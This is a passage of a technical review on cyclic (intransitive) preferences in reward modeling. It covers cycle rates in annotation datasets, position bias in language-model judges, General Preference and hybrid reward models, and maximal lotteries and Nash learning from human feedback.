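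Each of the 84 prompts contained one or two cyclic triples out of four, so between 2.9% and 5.8% of all triples were cyclic. Two text datasets give similar figures, though their chance rate is higher. Hui and Berberich had crowd workers compare 12 documents for each of 12 search queries, with at least three workers for each of the 66 pairs. Majority votes formed cycles in 97 of 2,640 triples, or 3.7%. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) reports that 96.2% of 892 triples of written arguments were transitive, so 3.8% were not. With random, independent labels, 25% of triples would be cyclic in both datasets.

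These rates may be lower than those for AI responses. Hui and Berberich chose equal numbers of documents from three levels of relevance, which made many comparisons easy. Two answers from the same language model are often closer in quality and so harder to compare. Hui and Berberich also excluded workers who got too many test questions wrong.

Over 96% of triples were transitive, but 11 of the 12 queries had at least one cycle, as we would expect from the theorem about large sets of responses.

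When workers could also call two documents equivalent, only 75% of triples were transitive. Amidei attributes the difference from strict preferences to different chance rates, but these explain only part of it. Transitivity was 85% of the way from chance to perfect for strict judgments, and 52% of the way when ties were allowed. Most of the violations came from triples with two or more ties, only 32% of which were transitive. Among triples without ties, 98% were transitive, so the extra violations were mostly not cycles.

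### Do low cycle rates rule out factions?

Zhu and colleagues also argue that majority votes should contain fewer cycles than random rankings would produce if people share a weak ranking with individual noise, and more if they form factions with unrelated tastes. The cycle rate did not exceed chance for any criterion, so they conclude that the designers did not form factions and that one model of their combined preferences should work better than separate models for different groups.

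But factions can also make cycles rarer. Suppose three designers share one ranking and the other two share a different one. The three win every vote, so the majority's preferences match their ranking and contain no cycles.

Even three factions do not necessarily raise the rate of cycles. If five designers split into factions of two, two and one, any two factions outvote the third, so the majority result is the same as with three voters. When the factions' rankings are unrelated, each triple forms a cycle 5.6% of the time. At most 22.2% of four-image prompts then contain a cycle, and the true figure is lower because some prompts contain two cyclic triples. The rate would rise far above chance only if the factions' rankings rotated, as ABC, BCA and CAB do. The low rates in TASTE are good evidence against that arrangement, but not against factions in general.

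The vote counts are more informative. If the annotators formed two factions of three and two, and the members of each always voted the same way, every pair would be either unanimous or split 3–2. But 17% of pairs were unanimous, 36% split 4–1 and 47% split 3–2. The 4–1 votes rule out such factions, though not looser ones whose members sometimes disagree.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how often each pair of designers agreed. In the first group, the pair that agreed least included the same designer on all five criteria. In the second group, one designer was in that pair on three of the four criteria. This looks more like a single dissenter than two camps, but a panel of five is too small to show much about how designers in general divide.

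### Cycles among whole chatbots

The Arena's votes can form cycles between language models, though not between responses to one prompt. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues found a cycle among three weak models in an early release of 33,000 conversations with 20 models. GPT4All-13B-snoozy had two more wins than losses against RWKV-4-Raven-14B, RWKV had 20 more wins than losses against ChatGLM-6B, and ChatGLM had two more against GPT4All.

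Reversing ChatGLM's two-vote lead over GPT4All would remove the cycle and put the nine weakest models in a consistent order, apart from one tie. With margins this small, the cycle could easily be an accident of who voted. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also finds that a selection of models from an Arena dataset has no complete ordering, but that GPT-4 beats every other model in the selection. A failure of transitivity among weaker models need not affect the choice of the best one.

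More recent analyses use a stricter test than looking for majority cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reports that the log-odds in Arena votes do not sum to zero around loops of models, and that the discrepancy is larger than sampling noise would explain. Bradley–Terry scores therefore cannot fit the votes exactly, but the votes need not contain a majority cycle, as the earlier example with majorities of 70%, 70% and 60% showed.

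Xing's explanation is that voters notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, but C's flaws are obvious next to B and hard to see next to A. Then B's lead over C looks too large and A's lead over C too small, though voters still favour the better model in every pair. Bakshi and colleagues object that if attention were the cause, votes between near-copies should be unusually close, but in the Arena they are unusually one-sided. They also report that models which allow intransitive win rates predict new Arena votes hardly any better than transitive ones, which would be surprising if strong cycles were common among these chatbots.

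### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, and these models produce the highest cycle rates in recent data. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three models, all since superseded, as judges of long answers to open-ended questions. Each model judged every comparison three times, and the majority verdict counted.

| Judge | Transitivity violations |
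|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |

These rates are not comparable with the human figures. Jahan and colleagues classify a triple as untestable if the first two choices mean the third cannot violate transitivity, for example when B beats both A and C. If the percentages exclude these triples, a judge that chose at random would violate transitivity 50% of the time instead of 25%, and the rates as a share of all triples would be lower than those in the table.

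Some of the violations may come from the order in which the two answers are shown. Jahan and colleagues illustrate their test with the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A. If the answers were shown in that order, a judge that always chose the first one would pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which is a cycle. Swapping the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama by about two percentage points but made little difference to GPT-4o, which also had the fewest violations.

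Position can matter much more than this. Zhu and colleagues showed each pair of designs to six open-weight vision-language models in both orders, and the models picked the same position both times on 44% to 87% of pairs. A developer can remove such effects by asking in both orders and averaging the answers, but this would not remove a cycle that comes from the content. Chawla and colleagues raise another possibility, that one language model draws on several transitive orderings.

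The dataset that Jahan and colleagues built contains 1.3 million human comparisons, but it can't provide a human cycle rate to compare with these figures. Nearly all of the comparisons come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the data's creators treated a comment as better than another if it was posted later and still had a higher score. If A is later and higher-scoring than B, and B than C, then A is later and higher-scoring than C, so these labels cannot form a cycle even if the readers' preferences did.

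### What a better dataset would need

A search found no public dataset in which the same people judged every pair among three or more AI-written responses to a prompt and then judged the pairs again. The studies of trained judges, crowd workers and designers each include part of this design, but none measures how often an annotator of AI-written text has a stable cyclic preference.

The missing study, in which one person would judge each triple twice, need not be enormous. Suppose annotators err on 20% of comparisons, the rate implied by the repeated judgments of ChatGPT answers. Someone with a transitive preference would then give the same cycle twice on 1.7% of triples, and someone with a cyclic preference on 26%. If 3% of preferences were truly cyclic, as Birnbaum estimated for choices between lotteries, repeated cycles would rise from 1.7% to 2.5% of triples. To have an 80% chance of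 detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,800 triples, or nearly 17,000 judgments. TASTE would contain more than that, 21,600, if every designer compared all six pairs. If annotators erred on only 10% of comparisons, about 330 triples would be enough.

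## What a Bradley–Terry fit loses, and whether richer models predict better

A developer can fit Bradley–Terry scores to any set of comparisons, transitive or not, and the fitting procedure does not flag cycles. How much this matters depends on what the scores get wrong and on whether a model that can represent cycles predicts real choices better.

### Fitting scores to a cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73.1% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. If a developer collects the three comparisons in equal numbers, the fitted scores tie, as they did in the two-to-one cycle, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A model that knew the true percentages would still have a loss of 0.582, because it couldn't predict which annotators would choose the less popular option. The fit's loss is therefore 0.111 nats per comparison higher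 than it needs to be.

If the developer compares A and B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted scores become 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fit with equal numbers | Fit with A and B ten times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 50% | 70% |
| B over C | 73% | 50% | 40% |
| C over A | 73% | 50% | 40% |

The ranking is now A, C, B, which contradicts the majority on two of the three pairs. The loss on the developer's own data falls to 0.623, which looks like an improvement. But on equal numbers of each pair, the same scores would give a loss of 0.736, which is worse than predicting 50% every time. Oversampling B and C would produce the ranking B, A, C, and oversampling C and A would produce C, B, A. Three developers could therefore get three different rankings from the same annotators, and collecting more data in the same proportions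 would only make each developer more confident in their own ranking.

According to Okahara and colleagues, when no set of scores reproduces the true probabilities, fitting converges on the scores whose predictions are closest to them. Distance here is the average extra loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones, weighted by how often each pair appears.

### Borda scores and the choice of pairs

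With equal sampling, the fitted scores follow the order of the Borda scores, or average win rates. The reason is that, at the lowest possible loss, the number of wins the model predicts for each response equals the number it actually has:

Σ_k σ(s_i − s_k) = Σ_k P(i over k).

Both sums run over all responses, and comparing a response with itself counts as half a win. The left side is the same increasing function of s_i for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate has a higher score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) established this link between reward models and Borda scores in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

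The rule has odd consequences even without a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 55% of the time. A developer who compares only these two will give A the higher score. Now suppose the developer adds a poor response D, which loses to A 70% of the time and to B 95% of the time. The average win rate is then 62.5% for A and 70% for B, so B scores higher, although annotators still prefer A to B 55% of the time.

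When some pairs appear more often than others, each term in the equation needs a weight n_ik, the number of comparisons between i and k:

Σ_k n_ik σ(s_i − s_k) = Σ_k n_ik P(i over k).

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, their true scores satisfy these equations whatever the weights, so the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the developer can estimate the scores. If annotators don't follow the model, the weights help determine the scores themselves. Reward models face this problem repeatedly because a language model's responses change during training, so new comparisons come from a different pool. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) distinguishes the reward a model learns from a dataset from the reward that would lead to good performance.

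### Splitting the log-odds into scores and cycles

A developer with an estimate for every pair can measure how far the comparisons are from fitting a single score. Let L(i, j) be the log-odds of preferring i to j, and let K be the number of responses. Give each response its average log-odds,

s(i) = (1/K) Σ_j L(i, j),

and write

L(i, j) = [s(i) − s(j)] + c(i, j).

The bracket is the score part and c is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for each response. Singh and Davidov explain that every such table splits into these two parts in exactly one way. In the 73.1% cycle, A has log-odds of 1 against B and −1 against C, which average to zero. The log-odds for B and for C also average to zero, so the score part is zero and the whole table is cyclic.

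These scores differ somewhat from those of a Bradley–Terry fit because they average log-odds instead of win rates. A response that wins 99% of the time against one rival and 50% against another has higher average log-odds than one that wins 90% against both, but a lower average win rate.

Most real tables would contain both parts. Suppose we keep the cyclic part of the example and add scores for A, B and C that fall in equal steps.

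| Step between scores | A over B | B over C | A over C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% | Cycle |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 45% | Cycle |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | 73% | Ranking A, B, C, but no set of scores fits |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 99% | Ranking A, B, C, strong stochastic transitivity holds |

Singh and Davidov calculate that the choices form a cycle only if the step is below 0.5, and that strong stochastic transitivity holds if it is above 2. The cyclic part is equally large in all four rows, so a model that includes a cyclic part can predict better than Bradley–Terry even if no majority cycle exists, and its better fit is not evidence of one.

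The cyclic part can also contain many more quantities than the score part. For K responses, the scores take K − 1 numbers and the cyclic part takes (K − 1)(K − 2)/2, which is 8 and 28 for nine responses. The source of the cyclic part is also hard to trace. If A, B and C are the only responses with a cyclic relation, the log-odds still fail to sum to zero around A, B and any fourth response, because that loop also includes the comparison of A with B. Singh and Davidov therefore search for the smallest set of three-way cycles that could produce the whole pattern. Their method is for numerical strengths of preference, while Okahara and colleagues apply a similar split to win-or-lose data. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures the departure from Bradley–Terry for each pair separately, also in log-odds.

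The score part doesn't necessarily measure quality. If annotators consistently prefer concise answers or familiar formats, this preference adds a fixed amount to some scores and leaves the sum around every loop at zero. Xing points out that Bradley–Terry can represent such a preference perfectly and still rank the worse response first. Modeling cycles would not help with this problem.

### Models of contests without a fixed ranking

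The split works for a fixed list of responses, but a reward model has to judge responses that nobody has compared. The most direct solution is a network, such as PairRM (2023), that takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is better. Such a network can represent cycles because it doesn't have to give each response its own score.

The main drawback of a network that reads pairs is the amount of computation it needs. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 passes, whereas a reward model can score all the responses in 100. The network's preference can also depend on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* notes that shuffling the order during training reduces this effect but leaves the output far from symmetric. Running every pair in both orders and taking half the difference between the two log-odds would remove the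 effect, but it doubles the number of passes to 9,900.

Researchers who study sports and games have found cheaper solutions, which give each player a few numbers. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, compare several of them. In the blade-chest model, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016, every player has a score s and two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. The log-odds that A beats B are

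blade(A)·chest(B) − blade(B)·chest(A) + s(A) − s(B).

A player can therefore have an attack that works especially well against one opponent's weakness.

Makhijani and Ugander's own model gives each player three scores and holds a noisy contest on each. The player who wins at least two of the three contests wins overall, with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of winning each contest. This is a noisy version of May's annotator, who picks whichever response is better on more criteria. With the values in the three-person voting table and logistic noise, B beats A 58% of the time, A beats C 58% and C beats B 58%. Multiplying all the values by three raises each figure to 91%. The model can reproduce any three percentages for three players, but not for every larger group.

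Makhijani and Ugander also prove that no model that allows cycles can have a concave log-likelihood. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood is concave in the scores, so it has a single peak, and a fitting procedure that keeps climbing will reach the best fit. Suppose a model that allows cycles also had a concave log-likelihood, and that A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Averaging the three players' parameters would then give a player whose chance of beating itself was at least the geometric mean of those three probabilities. That mean exceeds 50%, but a player must beat an identical copy exactly half the time. The result matters less for reward models, because a neural network's log-likelihood already has many peaks, even when the network outputs a single score.

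### The General Preference Model

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the best-known version for language models, the General Preference Model. Like an ordinary reward model, it reads one response at a time, but it outputs a vector instead of a score. With two coordinates, the log-odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B changes only the sign, so the order of presentation cannot affect which response the model prefers. If the second coordinate is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

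The product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together and by the sine of the angle from A to B. Three vectors of equal length, 120 degrees apart, therefore form a cycle, and a length of 1.07 gives each preference log-odds of 1. Larger versions add up several such products:

Σ_l λ_l (a_(2l−1) b_(2l) − a_(2l) b_(2l−1)).

The network computes the weights λ_l from the prompt, so a consideration can count for more on some prompts than on others. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on this model, traces the form to skew-symmetric bilinear utility, the kind Fishburn used for lotteries.

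The model still needs one pass per response, plus some multiplication that takes little compute. With 2K coordinates, it can reproduce any table of log-odds among K responses. The published experiments used between two and eight coordinates, so this guarantee covers sets of at most four responses.

The trained version also rescales every vector to length 1 for stability. With two coordinates, the log-odds then depend only on the angle between the two responses' vectors and start to fall once that angle exceeds 90 degrees, so Bradley–Terry is no longer an exact special case. With four coordinates, the model can again represent any bounded set of scores, because a spare coordinate can make up the difference in length.

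### Adding a score

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proposes the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds(A over B) = r(A) − r(B) + v(A)·W v(B).

Here r is the score, v is a vector with 2d coordinates, and W is a matrix that makes the last term change sign when A and B are swapped. The network outputs 2d + 1 numbers per response, so the total computation still grows linearly with the number of responses.

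The argument for the hybrid concerns a dominant response, one that beats every member of a cycle. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and D beats all three, as a correct answer might beat three wrong ones that fail in different ways. The General Preference Model cannot represent this with two coordinates, because D then beats only the responses whose vectors lie within 180 degrees anticlockwise of its own. A, B and C must all lie in that half-circle, where each one beats those further anticlockwise, so they form a ranking instead of a cycle. Four coordinates are enough, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other can represent D's advantage.

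The second half of the theorem says that for any fixed number of coordinates, there is some cycle that the model can't represent together with a dominant response. The proof doesn't establish this. It assigns one particular set of vectors to the responses in a cycle, repeating the same point on a circle in every pair of coordinates, and shows that no vector for D can beat them all. However, the four-coordinate arrangement from the first half can produce the same cycle with the same log-odds and still let D beat every response in it. A fixed number of coordinates does limit which tables a model can reproduce, but the hybrid's cyclic term has the same limit.

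The hybrid's extra score makes a ranking easier to learn. The cyclic term is bounded, so a high enough r(D) makes D beat everything, however the other vectors are arranged. But the paper notes that the hybrid is equivalent to a slightly larger version of the earlier General Preference Model in which one coordinate is the score and another is constant.

The two terms don't cleanly separate ranking from cycles either. The vector term is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1, so the vector term also included part of the ranking.

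### Results on data built to contain cycles

To test whether these models can learn cycles, researchers have built cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with four AI responses each, rated on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. They pick three responses and judge each pair on a different criterion, chosen so that the labels form a cycle.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the General Preference Model predicted every label correctly in all four datasets of cyclic preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry scores with random guessing, but the most such a model could score is 66.7%, because any ranking of three responses gets at least one comparison in a cycle wrong. Three of the four scores are close to that maximum. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training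 pairs, so the General Preference Model's perfect results may not carry over to new prompts.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added a fourth response that beats the other three, so half of the six comparisons involve this dominant response. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned to recognise the dominant response but remained at chance on the cycle, and then climbed towards 100%. The hybrid reached 75% faster than a four-coordinate General Preference Model and ended with higher accuracy. The two-coordinate version never learned the cycle, as expected from the first half of the theorem.

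Because the researchers put the cycles there, these results don't tell us how much the models would gain from the choices of real annotators.

### Results on ordinary benchmarks

Both papers also trained on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons from the Skywork collection and tested on RewardBench, where a model must prefer the better of two responses. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* added RewardBench 2, where the model chooses among four responses. The table gives average accuracy, using the best number of coordinates for each richer model.

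| Benchmark and base model | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it, first paper | 74.9% | 82.3% | |
| RewardBench, Gemma-2B-it, second paper | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B, first paper | 90.6% | 91.9% | |
| RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B, second paper | 90.5% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma-2B-it | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
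| RewardBench 2, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

With Gemma-2B-it, the hybrid scored 1.23 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2 than the best General Preference Model, which is its headline gain, and 1.70 points higher than Bradley–Terry. With the larger Llama model, Bradley–Terry narrowly beat the General Preference Model, and the hybrid led by 0.85 points.

The largest gain in the table comes from the first paper, which reported that the General Preference Model beat Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points on RewardBench with Gemma-2B-it. In the second paper the lead shrank to 1.2 points, mostly because the Bradley–Terry model scored 4.9 points higher than in the first. When two versions of the same baseline differ that much, a one-point improvement is hard to interpret.

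Sampling error is also a problem. The RewardBench 2 averages combine six subject areas with roughly 100 to 500 questions each, so each average has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The error in the difference between two models is probably smaller, since they answer the same questions, but the paper reports no error bars for these scores. It draws particular attention to the "Ties" questions, which have several correct answers. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% on these and Bradley–Terry 73.53%, which correspond to 76 and 75 right answers out of 102.

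### Cycles or added capacity?

A model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every question on these benchmarks right, because each question only requires ranking good responses above bad ones. Transitivity alone therefore can't explain the Bradley–Terry models' mistakes. A better network, different training settings or more data might have reduced those mistakes, and a richer output could help for similar reasons.

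A rough calculation suggests that cycles could explain only a small part of a 7.4-point gain in accuracy. In a 73.1% cycle, the best possible ranking predicts 57.7% of individual choices correctly, and the true probabilities predict 73.1%, a difference of 15.4 points. Majority votes on search results formed cycles in about 4% of triples. If annotation data contained cycles this strong at the same rate, a model that learned them all would gain about 0.6 points. It might gain a little more by correcting rankings that average win rates distort, as in the example with the poor response D.

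Design details that have little to do with cycles changed the results by similar amounts. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* removed three features one at a time: the prompt-dependent weights, the limit on the size of scores, and the fixed length of the vectors. Across 12 trials, the change in the average RewardBench 2 score ranged from a loss of 1.14 points to a gain of 0.58, and the score rose in three trials. With Gemma and two coordinates, removing the prompt-dependent weights left the hybrid only 0.09 points ahead of the best General Preference Model. The researchers also trained all three kinds of model with settings from earlier work on the General Preference Model, and these may not have been the best settings for Bradley–Terry.

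Makhijani and Ugander's results outside language modelling are consistent with this. They compared three models that all allow cycles and have the same number of parameters. The models differed most on Jester, a set of joke ratings, where the majority-vote model's error was about a third lower than the other two models' errors. Yet only 90 of the 161,700 triples of jokes were intransitive. Matches between characters in the video game Street Fighter had the highest rate of intransitive triples, 476 out of 6,545. There the majority-vote model tied with the blade-chest model, and its win probabilities were largely the same as those of a model with one score per character. In the strongest cycle the majority-vote model learned, the least certain of the three wins had a probability of 59%.

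To isolate the effect of cycles, researchers could train two versions of the hybrid with the same network and the same number of outputs. One version would use its extra outputs for a more flexible score and the other for the cyclic term. The test would need comparisons of all three pairs in many triples, to check whether the second version did better specifically in triples whose log-odds do not sum to zero.

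### When the network can tell more responses apart

A reward model can give two responses different scores only if its network represents them differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* uses this fact to divide the extra loss of a scalar reward model into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can match, even when the network distinguishes the responses.

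In the 73.1% cycle, suppose the network cannot distinguish A from C. Annotators prefer A to B 73.1% of the time and C to B 26.9% of the time, so A and C, treated as one response, beat B exactly half the time. Equal scores fit this perfectly, and the whole loss of 0.111 nats is embedding loss. A network that can distinguish A from C reveals the cycle, but the scores remain equal and the loss remains 0.111 nats, all of which is now agreement cost.

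The paper proves that the agreement cost is at least proportional to a weighted average of the squared sums of the log-odds around triples. It also measures the agreement cost and the embedding loss on synthetic data, Jester, sushi rankings, and human judgments of chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

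A larger representation that keeps every distinction in the smaller one cannot raise the lowest loss the reward model could reach, because the model can still give the newly separated responses equal scores. That last finding therefore doesn't mean that cycles make detailed representations harmful. When the total loss does rise, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores. The paper's theorem includes one such restriction, a limit on the gap between two scores.

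A stronger network leaves less embedding loss, so a larger share of the remaining error should be agreement cost, which a cyclic term can remove but scores cannot. If cycles were behind the benchmark gains, we might therefore expect the larger base model to benefit at least as much. Instead, the hybrid's lead over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2 was half as large with the 8-billion-parameter Llama as with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Two models from different families are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the extra outputs mainly compensate for a weaker network.

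## How to choose among responses when preferences are cyclic

A model that can represent cycles, such as the General Preference Model, predicts which of two responses people prefer, but it does not determine which response a language model should give. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, people would prefer another response to whichever one the language model gives. This problem does not arise when each response has a single score, because some response always has the highest score. Without such scores, a developer needs a rule for choosing, and the main rules can disagree even when there are only three responses.

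### Three rules for one cycle

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% of the time and C to A 60% of the time.

One rule is to pick the response with the highest Borda score, which is its average win rate against the other responses. A averages 60%, C 50% and B 40%, so the rule picks A. A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of each pair would also pick A. The rule uses every comparison and finds the response most likely to beat a randomly drawn rival, but the result depends on the pool of rivals. In an even cycle, where each response beats the next two times out of three, all three average 50%. Adding an exact copy of A raises C's average to 56%, because C now has two rivals that it usually beats. This is a problem in practice because language models often write near-copies of the same answer.

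Another rule is to pick the response that beats every other response in a majority vote, which voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. Such a response can exist even when others form a cycle. The cycle above has no Condorcet winner, so the rule doesn't select a response. This may not happen often. A Condorcet winner always exists when no votes are tied and there is no cycle, so at least 88% of the prompts in the graphic designers' data had one.

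The third rule, the maximal lottery, always gives an answer. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. The margin M(i, j) is the share of people who prefer i to j minus the share who prefer j to i, and M(p, q) is the average margin of lottery p over lottery q. This average follows Fishburn's formula for skew-symmetric utility, with vote margins in place of one person's strengths of preference. The lottery p is maximal if M(p, q) is at least zero for every lottery q, including those that always give the same response.

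### Why a maximal lottery always exists

Suppose two players choose lotteries p and q, and the second player pays the first M(p, q). By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, there is a value v such that the first player can guarantee receiving at least v on average, and the second can guarantee paying no more than v on average. Their best guarantees are therefore v and −v. Swapping the players changes only the sign of M, so they are in identical positions and these guarantees must be equal, which means v is zero. The first player therefore has a lottery that never loses on average to any other, which is the definition of a maximal lottery.

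In an even cycle, every majority has the same margin. Let a, b and c be the lottery's probabilities of giving A, B and C. To avoid losing to A, the lottery must give C, which beats A, at least as often as B, which loses to A. So c ≥ b. The same argument for B and C gives a ≥ c and b ≥ a. All three conditions hold only if each probability is one-third.

In the uneven example, the margins are 0.6 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A. The conditions become

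- against A: 0.2c − 0.6b ≥ 0
- against B: 0.6a − 0.2c ≥ 0
- against C: 0.2b − 0.2a ≥ 0

These imply 3a ≥ c ≥ 3b ≥ 3a, so the lottery selects A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%. In any cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share although A has the highest average win rate. A beats B by a wide margin, so a lottery that includes B needs a large share of C, the only response that beats A, to avoid losing to A on average.

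Adding a copy of one response does not change the probabilities of the others here. With a copy of A added to the even cycle, A and its copy have a combined probability of one-third, and B and C still have one-third each.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument for the rule in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, with three or more options, no way of combining people's rankings into one can respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid having a dictator. The paper cites a 2020 theorem by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt about rules that rank lotteries instead of single options. Under some technical assumptions about people's preferences, exactly one such rule meets comparable conditions and treats everyone alike, and the lottery it ranks first is the maximal lottery.

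### When the lottery mixes

Liu and colleagues, who proved the theorem on majority cycles, also show that if no pair of responses is tied, a maximal lottery mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others by majority. A lottery that always gives the same response is maximal only if that response loses to none of the others, which, without ties, makes it a majority winner. Conversely, if there is a majority winner, any lottery that sometimes gives another response loses to it on average, so it is not maximal.

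A mixture must contain at least three responses, because with only two, always giving the stronger one would beat the mixture. Its responses all come from the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside the group. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of summaries of the French Revolution, where there may be no summary that beats all the others, but a group of good ones could each beat everything outside the group. Some members of the group may still get a probability of zero. Liu and colleagues describe a cycle of four responses in which the lottery assigns a probability of one third to each of three responses and zero to the fourth.

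Liu and colleagues argue that mixing preserves minority preferences and that it will usually occur. Under the Luce model with bounded weights, the chance that m annotators have a majority winner among n responses shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉). With three annotators, it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. The objection to their theorem on cycles applies here too. The population that the Luce model describes has a majority winner, so when a small panel has none, the lottery mixes responses because of sampling error, not because the population is divided.

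Nor does a maximal lottery protect minorities in general. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, it gives A every time.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model already assigns a probability to every response it could write, so it is itself a lottery. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed training it towards the maximal one. They replace the reward model with a preference model that reads two responses together, as PairRM does. They then look for the language model π that does best against its strongest opponent:

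max over π, min over π′, of P(π over π′).

When both players use the solution, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by switching. A margin is twice the win rate minus one, so the game has the same solution with either as the payoff. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this solution is the maximal lottery if people with no preference choose at random. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues had considered the same objective earlier that year.

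Munos and colleagues also penalise both players for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the model before this stage of training. With a penalty of strength τ there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it each response has a probability proportional to

μ(y) × e^(P(y over π)/τ).

This resembles the formula for training on a reward model, but it replaces a response's score with its win rate against the trained model itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept introduced in 1995 to describe players who choose better options more often but not always.

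The penalty can override a majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model gives both equal probability. With the penalty weight τ at 0.01, the trained model gives A more than 99.9% of the time, but with τ at 0.1 it does so only 73% of the time. If the reference model was ten times as likely to give B as A, the trained model gives A only 21% of the time with τ at 0.1. The results about majority winners therefore apply in the limit of a very small penalty.

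Training works by self-play. The current model generates one response to a prompt, and an opponent generates another. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins. The algorithm subtracts one-half and the first response's penalty from this probability, then makes that response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative. The process repeats with a new prompt.

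The choice of opponent matters because simple self-play can cycle. The best reply to a model that always answers A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A again. An older remedy is to play against the average of all past versions, but keeping many versions of a large language model takes a lot of storage. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the reference model. They prove that the latest version approaches the equilibrium, and that after T steps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Halving the penalty τ quadruples the number of steps needed for the same guarantee. The proof assumes that the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately, which a neural network cannot do.

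In a text summarisation test judged by the language model PaLM 2 Large, Nash-MD worked best when its training opponent contained only a small share of the reference model. With a blending weight of 0.125, it beat pure self-play 59% of the time and a model trained on a reward model 60% of the time. A model trained only against the fixed reference lost to the reward-trained one 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with reward-based training is not fair, because the two methods learned from different models of preference. The results also don't show whether the preferences contained any cycles.

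### What later methods changed

Later work has mostly changed how training reaches the equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues introduced Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) in 2024. It samples several responses from the current model and rewards each one for its win rate against the others. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use these rewards. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) explains that the guarantee of reaching the equilibrium applies to the average of all the model versions produced during training, not to the last one.

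*REBEL* (2024) replaces the reinforcement-learning algorithm with a series of regressions. For each pair of responses, it fits the change in the log-ratio of their probabilities to the difference in their rewards. Gao, Chang and colleagues note that the method extends to intransitive preferences. One way to do this is to use each response's win rate against the current model as its reward.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trains the language model first on the score part of the hybrid preference model, then gradually adds the cyclic part. With a preference model built on Gemma-2B-it, the trained language model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and a win rate of 46.8% on Arena-Hard. These win rates were higher than those of an earlier self-play method that used Bradley–Terry or General Preference Model preferences. But the comparison changes both the preference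 model and the training schedule, so it doesn't show how much the cyclic part contributed.

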